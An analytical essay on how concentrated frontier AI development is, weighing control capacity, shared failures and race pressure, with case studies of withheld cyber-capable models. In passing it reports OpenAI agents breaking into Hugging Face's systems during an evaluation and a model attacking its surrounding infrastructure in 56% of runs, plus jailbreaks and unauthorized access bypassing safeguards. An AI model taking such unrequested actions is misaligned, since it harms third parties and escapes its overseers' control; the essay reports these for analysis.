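# Concentration of AI development in a few labs or states: control, systemic fragility and race pressure

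## How concentrated frontier AI development is, and what is traded against what

A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Concentration is the degree to which frontier development, or an input to it such as chips, is limited to a few organisations or states. Few organisations are frontier developers. Dozens of companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, but from March 2023 to August 2026 only three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) ranked first on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI.

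People who worry about dangerous AI disagree on whether its development is too concentrated or not concentrated enough. A government that wants every new model tested before release can manage this more easily with three companies than with fifty. But its job gets harder if one of the three hides a bad test result, or if a flaw in one product reaches half the country's hospitals at once.

### Why so few organisations build frontier models

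Frontier AI development is concentrated mainly because it requires so much money in advance. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) on thousands of specialised chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) lists the costs: chips, fast memory, networking, data-centre capacity, electricity, cooling, engineers and many repeated experiments. Much of this spending comes before the first customer pays, so firms that can finance a project internally, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, start with an advantage. That advantage compounds because computing power makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next data centre.

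*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, identifies two further barriers. Specialised skills are scarce, and a developer with many users can collect data from them to improve its next model. According to the brief, the five largest US technology firms invested $400 billion in buildings and equipment (capital expenditure) in 2025 and are forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. Not all of this spending goes to AI, but a newcomer has to bid against these firms for chips and electricity.

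Developers need much less computation to follow the leaders than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Nine months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (149.7 against 147.1) after about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a fiftieth as many. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but a gap of that kind would explain why dozens of developers exist but very few ever take the lead.

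### Four things that "concentration" can mean

Concentration can mean few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, few developers of models, few states, or few people making the decisions. These have recently changed independently of one another.

The supply of AI computing power is concentrated in a few companies. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and the three largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, had 74% of theirs. The Nvidia figure leaves out other kinds of chip, such as the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Epoch AI measures the AI chips that companies own in equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The underlying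 data miss some owners, so these shares are less certain than they look, but ownership is becoming more concentrated.

Owning the chips and building frontier models on them are separate businesses, though Google does both. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The world therefore has enough hardware for more frontier developers than there are now, but whether a new one can rent it depends largely on five owners, some of which would be its competitors.

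The market for developers looks more open at first sight. The OECD counted nine developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers at what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from two to eight in three years.

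That last figure, eight, counts companies with a model on the OECD's AI Economic Frontier, which is the best performance a buyer can get *at a given price*. A small, cheap model is on this frontier if nothing better costs as little, even when far more capable models are available at higher prices. A company can therefore reach the OECD's frontier without being a frontier developer in the sense used here, so the count is a poor guide to how many companies could build the most dangerous model of the year.

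Epoch's index is the better guide to the top of the range. It combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which overtook it in February 2024, was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The count of 17 can overstate turnover among companies, because it rises even when a company overtakes its own model.

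In Epoch AI's later table, which also lists 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, OpenAI made twelve of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. First place passed from one company to another nine times, though at least one of those changes is doubtful. Epoch's July edition still had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a fraction of a point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the later edition reverses the order, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Epoch counts any rise in the score as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it ignored differences that aren't statistically significant. Seven weeks is therefore a reasonable indication of how closely the leaders follow one another, but a poor indication of how many companies take the lead.

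Frontier AI development is even more concentrated by country. Every model that led the index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap has since been near the low end of that range. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores between the best American models of February and March 2026, which puts it a little over four months behind. The gap in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling.

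The number of people who decide is the hardest of the four to measure, and neither the OECD nor Epoch tries. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for when a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. These conditions include who may use a model, for what research, and when the firm may suspend an account. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, the decisions are opaque and nobody can get them reviewed. Size alone does not meet these criteria, so a large company with an effective appeals process might pose less risk than a small one without. Similarly, increasing the number of developers from three to eight may only add five small groups of executives who are as free of outside review as the first three.

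Entering the market has become easier, but the same three companies have stayed at the top and ownership of the hardware has become more concentrated. Good figures support calling the market either open or an oligopoly, and the OECD describes it both ways in the same paragraph.

### What is traded against what

Having fewer developers may increase the capacity for control, but it may also make shared failures larger and keep more evidence private. Race pressure may fall or persist. Each of these causal claims could be wrong.

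Control capacity is the practical ability to test a model, limit who uses it, monitor its use, and pause or withdraw it. Much of it depends on access control, the rules and technical measures that determine who may use a model or a particular capability of it. A developer that runs its model on its own or rented machines can block a user or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. When there are fewer developers, fewer organisations might decide to publish their models' weights. This may delay public access to similar capabilities only briefly, since the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by just four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents,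 for instance in cybersecurity and finance, so a restriction can be a safety measure and also give the firms with access a commercial advantage.

One disadvantage of concentration is systemic fragility, the tendency of one failure to harm many users or institutions at once because they depend on the same thing. It usually takes the form of a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier, method or flaw. Counting developers can understate this risk because, as Marciniak points out, models from different companies may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A bank that buys from two developers as a precaution gains little if both run in the same data centre. Splitting its work between OpenAI and Anthropic would give it some protection against a cloud failure, because the two companies have different main sources of computing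 power, which Epoch AI lists as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Google and Amazon for Anthropic. It would not protect the bank against a flaw in a training method that both companies use.

Private evidence is the test results, incident records and usage data that a developer holds and does not let outsiders check. It produces information asymmetry, meaning that developers know things about their systems that governments, users and rivals do not. Concentration probably makes this worse, because checking a frontier model takes much of the same equipment and skill as building one. Marciniak notes that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. But a concentrated industry need not be secretive. Outsiders could learn more about three companies that each admit an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor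 with access to systems and records similar to an employee's) than about thirty that admit none.

The link to race pressure is the least certain. Race pressure is the incentive to develop or release AI sooner, and less safely, because a rival may get there first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing as a risk amplifier, meaning that it makes every other harm more likely and more severe. It also lists concentrated power among the harms. The obvious remedy for concentrated power is more developers, but that may increase racing. Having fewer developers would not necessarily reduce racing either, since two rivals are enough for a race, and the lead has been changing every couple of months even though only three companies have ever held it.

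Reducing the number of AI developers from fifty to three makes supervision easier and still leaves rivals in place. A reduction from two to one removes the last rival, provided that nobody else is close behind. Customers then have no other product to switch to, and no other organisation can say from experience whether the developer's safety claims are plausible. An argument for having fewer developers that is convincing for one of these reductions may therefore not hold for the other.

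It also matters whether the developers are companies or states. A government can order companies on its territory to test, wait or merge, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. If the US government merged every American developer into one, the domestic race would stop, but the Chinese developer Moonshot would still be about four months behind. A state also has police and an army, so whoever directs its AI project could abuse it in ways a company's chief executive could not. Arguments about companies mostly concern markets, liability and regulation, and they apply poorly to governments, where the hard questions are about treaties and how to verify compliance.

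There are four positions on how concentrated frontier AI development should be. Those who favour few developers argue that a dangerous capability is easier to test and withhold when few organisations have it. Those who favour many expect failures to stay smaller and more people to be able to check the work. Supporters of a centralised project, a single state-led or international effort that replaces several competing developers, believe that developers will race as long as they have competitors. The fourth group would keep a few developers under a common rule, which limits the speed or conduct of every frontier developer at once, because a pledge by one company leaves its rivals free to go faster.

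## The case for few developers: dangerous capabilities can be tested and withheld

Most people who want few developers are worried about misuse. A model that finds and exploits software flaws as well as an expert does is useful both to a bank's security team and to criminals trying to rob it. The developer can't make the model work only for the security team, but it can decide who uses the model as long as it keeps the weights on machines it controls. The case for few developers depends on that control, and on the claim that it works only if nearly every organisation able to build such a model uses it.

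### What a developer can do with a closed model

Before release, the developer tests the finished model for dangerous abilities and can let an outside institute do the same. A company that publishes its weights can do this too. The Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But if the tests missed something, a closed developer can still restrict access to its model after release, while a company can't take back weights it has published.

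A developer that keeps its weights private can also choose who uses the model. It might give a few organisations the full model and everyone else a restricted version, then widen the first group as it learns more. If it publishes the weights, it loses this control once any recipient posts a copy.

Once people are using the model, the developer can monitor them. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, block what looks harmful in real time, and staff can later look for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Customers lose some privacy as a result. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps 30 days of data from anyone who uses its most capable cybersecurity models. A developer can't monitor people who run published weights on their own hardware, because it receives no data from them.

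A developer can also patch, suspend or withdraw a closed model. Anthropic suspended and patched Fable 5 in June 2026. It had released the model to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and had released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30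 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

A developer that had published the model's weights could not have done any of this. It is unclear whether the suspension prevented any harm, since Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The episode is good evidence that a developer can suspend and repair a closed model within weeks, though it gives little reason to think that anyone knows when to do so.

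Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute for these controls, because anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got it to comply by asking again a few times, without altering the weights. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without resistance.

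All of this is an argument for closed developers, and fifty of them could test and withhold dangerous models as well as three could. The number matters because a single exception is enough to end the control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer able to build a dangerous model has a 5% chance per year of publishing its weights or losing them to a thief. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* developers does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14% for three developers and 92% for fifty. Nobody knows the real chances, and they surely aren't independent, since one company's release makes the next one easier to justify, but it is hard to dispute that more developers means more risk. However, *n* includes every organisation able to build such a model, so it keeps growing as followers catch up.

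### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in existing code. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. It had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

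Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with software. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and one that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weak points. Anthropic therefore had no separate dangerous component to leave out. By the company's count, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A general release would have let every subscriber find more of them before anyone had fixed the first ones.

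Anthropic responded by giving defenders access first, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

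AISI also had early access, and its results are the best outside evidence on whether the caution was justified. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model had completed any task at that level.

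These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built simulated networks, which it calls ranges, for its second kind of test. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

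The target was easy to attack because nobody was defending the network, it lacked common protective software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, although it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than the industrial part.

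That failure didn't last. AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A single test before release can therefore go out of date even if the product keeps its name. This helps the case for closed models, since the developer can retest and tighten access, but an institute with access to only one early version may end up vouching for a version that has since been replaced.

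The early access seems to have done some good. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The count doesn't show how many of those bugs an attacker could have used, but the increase is consistent with a real head start.

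Anthropic released a version of the technology to the public, Fable 5, nine weeks after the announcement, and has kept the same division since. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's internal Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, which the company uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical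 cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its coming model Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it said that Astra was its first model to reach it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Expert testers then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built a browser attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web file, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to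 give an ordinary user account full control.

The browser and operating system in these tests were hardened, which answers the main doubt about the ranges AISI used to test Mythos Preview. But the results call for more caution than AISI's figures in another respect, because they come from OpenAI itself, which also built one of the tests.

OpenAI planned two kinds of access. In the general release, Astra refuses dangerous cyber requests, and classifiers check what gets through. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter refusals and closer monitoring. The system can also pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities first to a small group of "alpha testers" and intended to extend them later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The strong exploit results are for Astra with Daybreak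 Blue access, so the version ordinary subscribers get is considerably less capable at hacking than those results suggest.

OpenAI tested the barrier between the two with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That's a big improvement, but it leaves about one attempt in twelve for the classifiers to catch, and a patient attacker can keep trying.

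Withholding a model does not address another danger OpenAI names, which is that a model with these skills could take harmful actions nobody asked for inside the company before any release. Other OpenAI models had already taken such actions. Agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its training. In a later test modelled on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra did not do so in any run. While a model exists only inside the company, the public depends on how well the company contains it.

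### How long withholding works

Withholding a capability is meant to create a temporary protection window, the time between when defenders get the capability and when attackers can get it without safeguards. The usual way to estimate the window's length is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. General ability may not predict hacking ability well, so AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks alone. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

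AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. This slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. On "The Last Ones", its V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was released. AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its testers may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models by not tuning their set-up for them.

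Both models came out before any open-weight developer had matched the large jump that closed models made in April, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how quickly one will. Later evidence suggests that the jump gave defenders some time. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3, by then the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Counting back from the date of that estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives an earlier date. Open-weight models had therefore probably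 still not matched the April jump by October, but they were close.

A window can also shrink when another developer releases a closed model with similar capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and AISI found that it too could complete "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had its own safeguards and could still ban users, so the release was very different from publishing weights. But after about two weeks, Anthropic's decision to withhold its model was not enough by itself to keep that level of skill from the public. This is probably the best reason for a supporter of withholding to want few developers, but it's also a reason to doubt that any one of them can do much alone.

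A software company with early access can use the model to find security flaws in its own code, then write and test fixes and send them to users. An organisation that only uses software can take the steps AISI recommends, which are prompt security updates, strict access controls, secure settings and thorough logging. None of these requires a frontier model. Four to seven months is long enough to make useful progress on this work, at least for an organisation with competent staff and software it can update centrally.

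Attackers can exploit a flaw after its fix is published but before every machine has installed it. The fix shows them where the flaw was, but turning that into an exploit used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them on its own. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which the source code isn't public. Those attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open-weight models can now do some of this too. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had built working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

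This makes the protection window shorter than the capability lag suggests. When defenders use a withheld model to fix hundreds of bugs, they protect everyone who updates quickly, but the fixes also give attackers hints about the flaws in systems that haven't been updated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, one critic of open release points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. A programmer who blogs as jyn argued in September that Project Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time. jyn thinks AI has made it fast to find and fix flaws, and that the hard part is getting the fixes installed. Even a seven-month window is too short for a hospital whose equipment can take updates only once a year.

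Low prices add to the problem once the window closes. At the advertised rates, one long attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these at long attacks, but an attacker may accept that in exchange for about seventy attempts for the price of one with Claude Opus. By the summer, hackers in Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, according to a security consultant cited in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

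The estimates cover only cyber skills, and the idea of a window doesn't apply well to Anthropic's other worry, biological weapons. A software maker can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but vaccines and laboratory controls take far longer, so delaying a dangerous biological capability by a few months might achieve very little.

### The condition: nobody steals the weights

Every advantage described so far depends on keeping a closed model's weights from being stolen. A thief can use the stolen weights as if the model were open-weight, and later suspending access to the model won't affect the copy.

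The early record isn't reassuring. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group used information about the company's past practices, which other hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor, to guess where the model was. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access and had been using the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks.

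The unauthorized users had access to Mythos Preview but not a copy of its weights, an important difference because Anthropic could still shut them out. Even so, Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release, and people it hadn't selected got in through a supplier on the first day. The more defenders a developer admits, the more suppliers and accounts it has to trust. Glasswing participants could also reach the model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends on more than Anthropic's own staff.

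Having few developers leaves fewer places to guard, though each becomes a more attractive target. Some supporters of a single centralised project believe it could protect weights better than several companies can. But a rival may not need to steal weights, because it can train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. The Decoder raises the possibility that distillation explains why Kimi K3 does so much worse at exploits than the leading American models. One possible reason is that a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives its imitators few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on the public version would lengthen the protection window as well as stop individual attackers.

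### Who gets protected, and on whose word

Someone has to decide which defenders get access first, and so far private companies have mostly done so. Andy Konwinski objects to this in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but he rejects the conclusion that a few firms should decide who may work at the frontier and on what. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make the model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing system. The policy used the same kind of control that stops hackers to hinder rivals, and Anthropic dropped it after criticism.

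The choice of which defenders get access has favoured American organisations. Large American technology firms dominated the first list of Glasswing partners. When the US government began to relax its restrictions on Mythos 5 in June, some US organisations got it back first, and partners elsewhere had to wait. Anthropic's verification programmes now let security teams apply, which is fairer than invitation only, but the company still decides who passes. A power company in a country that is a low priority for both Anthropic and the US government has little reason to feel protected by these arrangements. I think this is the most serious objection to withholding as companies practise it today, though the objection is to who controls the access list rather than to having one.

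Withholding a model can also be good for business. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* points out that if attackers might get a powerful model, defenders have to pay for one at least as good, which gives the top developers a large source of revenue and protection from competitors. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026). Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising for it. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* cites AISI's caveats as grounds for doubting that Mythos Preview was the threat Anthropic described.

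The danger can still be real when a developer has a commercial motive for describing it, however. AISI, which had no product to sell, found a clear step up from earlier models. The later checkpoint succeeded on both ranges, which further weakened Quinn's case, although neither range had active defenders. Readers who suspect marketing have good reason to want independent tests before believing a developer, but they should take the results of those tests into account.

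Those tests depend on the developer's cooperation. AISI was given early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but a developer can also refuse access. The White House's framework for reviewing closed frontier models is voluntary. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. These terms are generous, but Anthropic set them, and the company itself says that regulation should make such rules binding on all frontier developers.

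Testers avoid this dependence when a model's weights are published. AISI could run GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro through other providers without their developers' help, and some of its safety research requires weights that closed developers don't share. But unless the publisher chooses to share a model early, as Z.ai did, outsiders can test it independently only once everyone else has the weights too. A bad result can then warn defenders but can't stop the release. A legal right to test closed models before release would give outsiders both independence and time, and would be far easier to enforce against three companies than against fifty.

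## The case for many developers: failures stay smaller and more people can check

If three companies build every frontier model, one company's mistake can reach a large share of users before anyone outside the company knows. People who want more developers worry about this more than about misuse, although many accept that misuse is a real danger. They want customers to have another model to switch to when one fails, and enough people working on the technology that somebody notices what the developer missed.

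### What supporters of dispersal want

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Few people can do that with the most advanced AI systems, because universities have little access to them, even though university research made them possible. He proposes a "research commons" in which universities, companies and public funders would share large-scale computing and access to leading models.

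Konwinski's precedent is the internet. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but the internet stayed open because people like Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use. The comparison is weaker on cost, because copying a protocol costs almost nothing, while Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. He doesn't expect the commons to match the largest companies' budgets. It would probably add more checkers and research ideas than it would add frontier developers.

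Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants. He has argued in interviews since 2023 that a handful of American companies shouldn't control all of these assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs more than a few newspapers. He sees open-weight models as a way to get that variety, since a group that could never afford to train a frontier model can still adapt a published one to its own language and values.

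Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023 that open science and open-source AI prevent black-box systems and make companies more accountable. Both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it, because Hugging Face's business depends on openness and OpenAI's and Anthropic's depend on selling access to closed models.

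In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can keep capable models in a few hands for long. They think that trying to do so makes society more fragile, because more and more applications come to depend on a few models. They would instead aim for resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever its source. A good email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

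The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026) that competition will make models safer, because corporate buyers who can choose between equally capable models will pick the safer one and developers will respond. As a warning, he cites Western Union, which bought up its rivals in the American telegraph business and then neglected its network. By his figures, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States when a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England.

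The AI frontier doesn't look like that yet, since its few leaders keep overtaking one another and prices have fallen. A bigger problem with Frazier's argument about buyers is that it covers only harms to the buyer. A company whose systems are vulnerable to attack by someone else's model has no say in which model that person buys.

### How one failure reaches many users

A failure can affect many users if they all depend on one model, if models from different developers share a flaw, or if competing developers rely on the same cloud provider, network company or testing contractor.

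Having more suppliers can make a widespread AI failure less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and that a failure cuts off all of its users. With one supplier, the chance that more than half of all use is cut off is 10%. With three suppliers of equal size that fail independently, at least two would have to fail in the same year, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

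Now suppose that all three also depend on a shared component, such as a cloud provider, that has a 3% chance of failing and would stop all three if it failed. The chance that more than half of all use fails is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.028, or about 5.7%, which is about twice the chance without the shared component.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | More than half of use fails | All use fails | Some use fails |
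|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three equal, independent suppliers | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three equal suppliers with a shared component | 5.7% | 3.1% | 29.3% |
| Three independent suppliers, one with 60% of users | 10% | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The shared component has its largest effect on the chance of a total failure, which it makes about thirty times as likely. Adding suppliers does little to reduce that chance. With five suppliers sharing the component, the chance of losing more than half of all use would fall to 3.8%, but no number of suppliers could bring it below 3%. Three suppliers are still much better than one, because a single supplier that relied on the same component would fail 12.7% of the time.

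Many new developers can enter the industry and hardly reduce this risk if most people keep using the same developer. Frazier puts OpenAI's share of the consumer market for AI services at about 60%. If one of three suppliers has 60% of the users, more than half of all use fails whenever that supplier does, which brings the probability back to 10%.

Spreading use across more suppliers doesn't change the average amount of failure. If each supplier has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 10% of use fails each year, whether there is one supplier or three independent ones. With three, failures are more frequent but usually affect only some users. That is better for a service like healthcare, where one hospital can send patients to another, but worse if any single failure would be a disaster.

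### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers call reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. The obvious danger is a shared failure, like a disease that kills every plant. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that monoculture can be harmful even if no such failure occurs.

In their model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some errors, or use a more accurate but still imperfect algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next choice from a ranking with the same errors. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm assesses the remaining candidates independently and may spot somebody the first firm underrated.

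Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms can each prefer to use the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other does, and yet hire worse people between them than if neither had used it. This happens only if the algorithm's advantage is small enough, since both firms gain from sharing a nearly perfect ranking. So buyers who each sensibly choose the best model may still end up with too little variety among their models.

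More developers would help with this only if their models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested that on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

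Goel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. Models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Models grading other models' answers also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. So a developer that uses a rival's model to check its own gets a less independent opinion than it might think.

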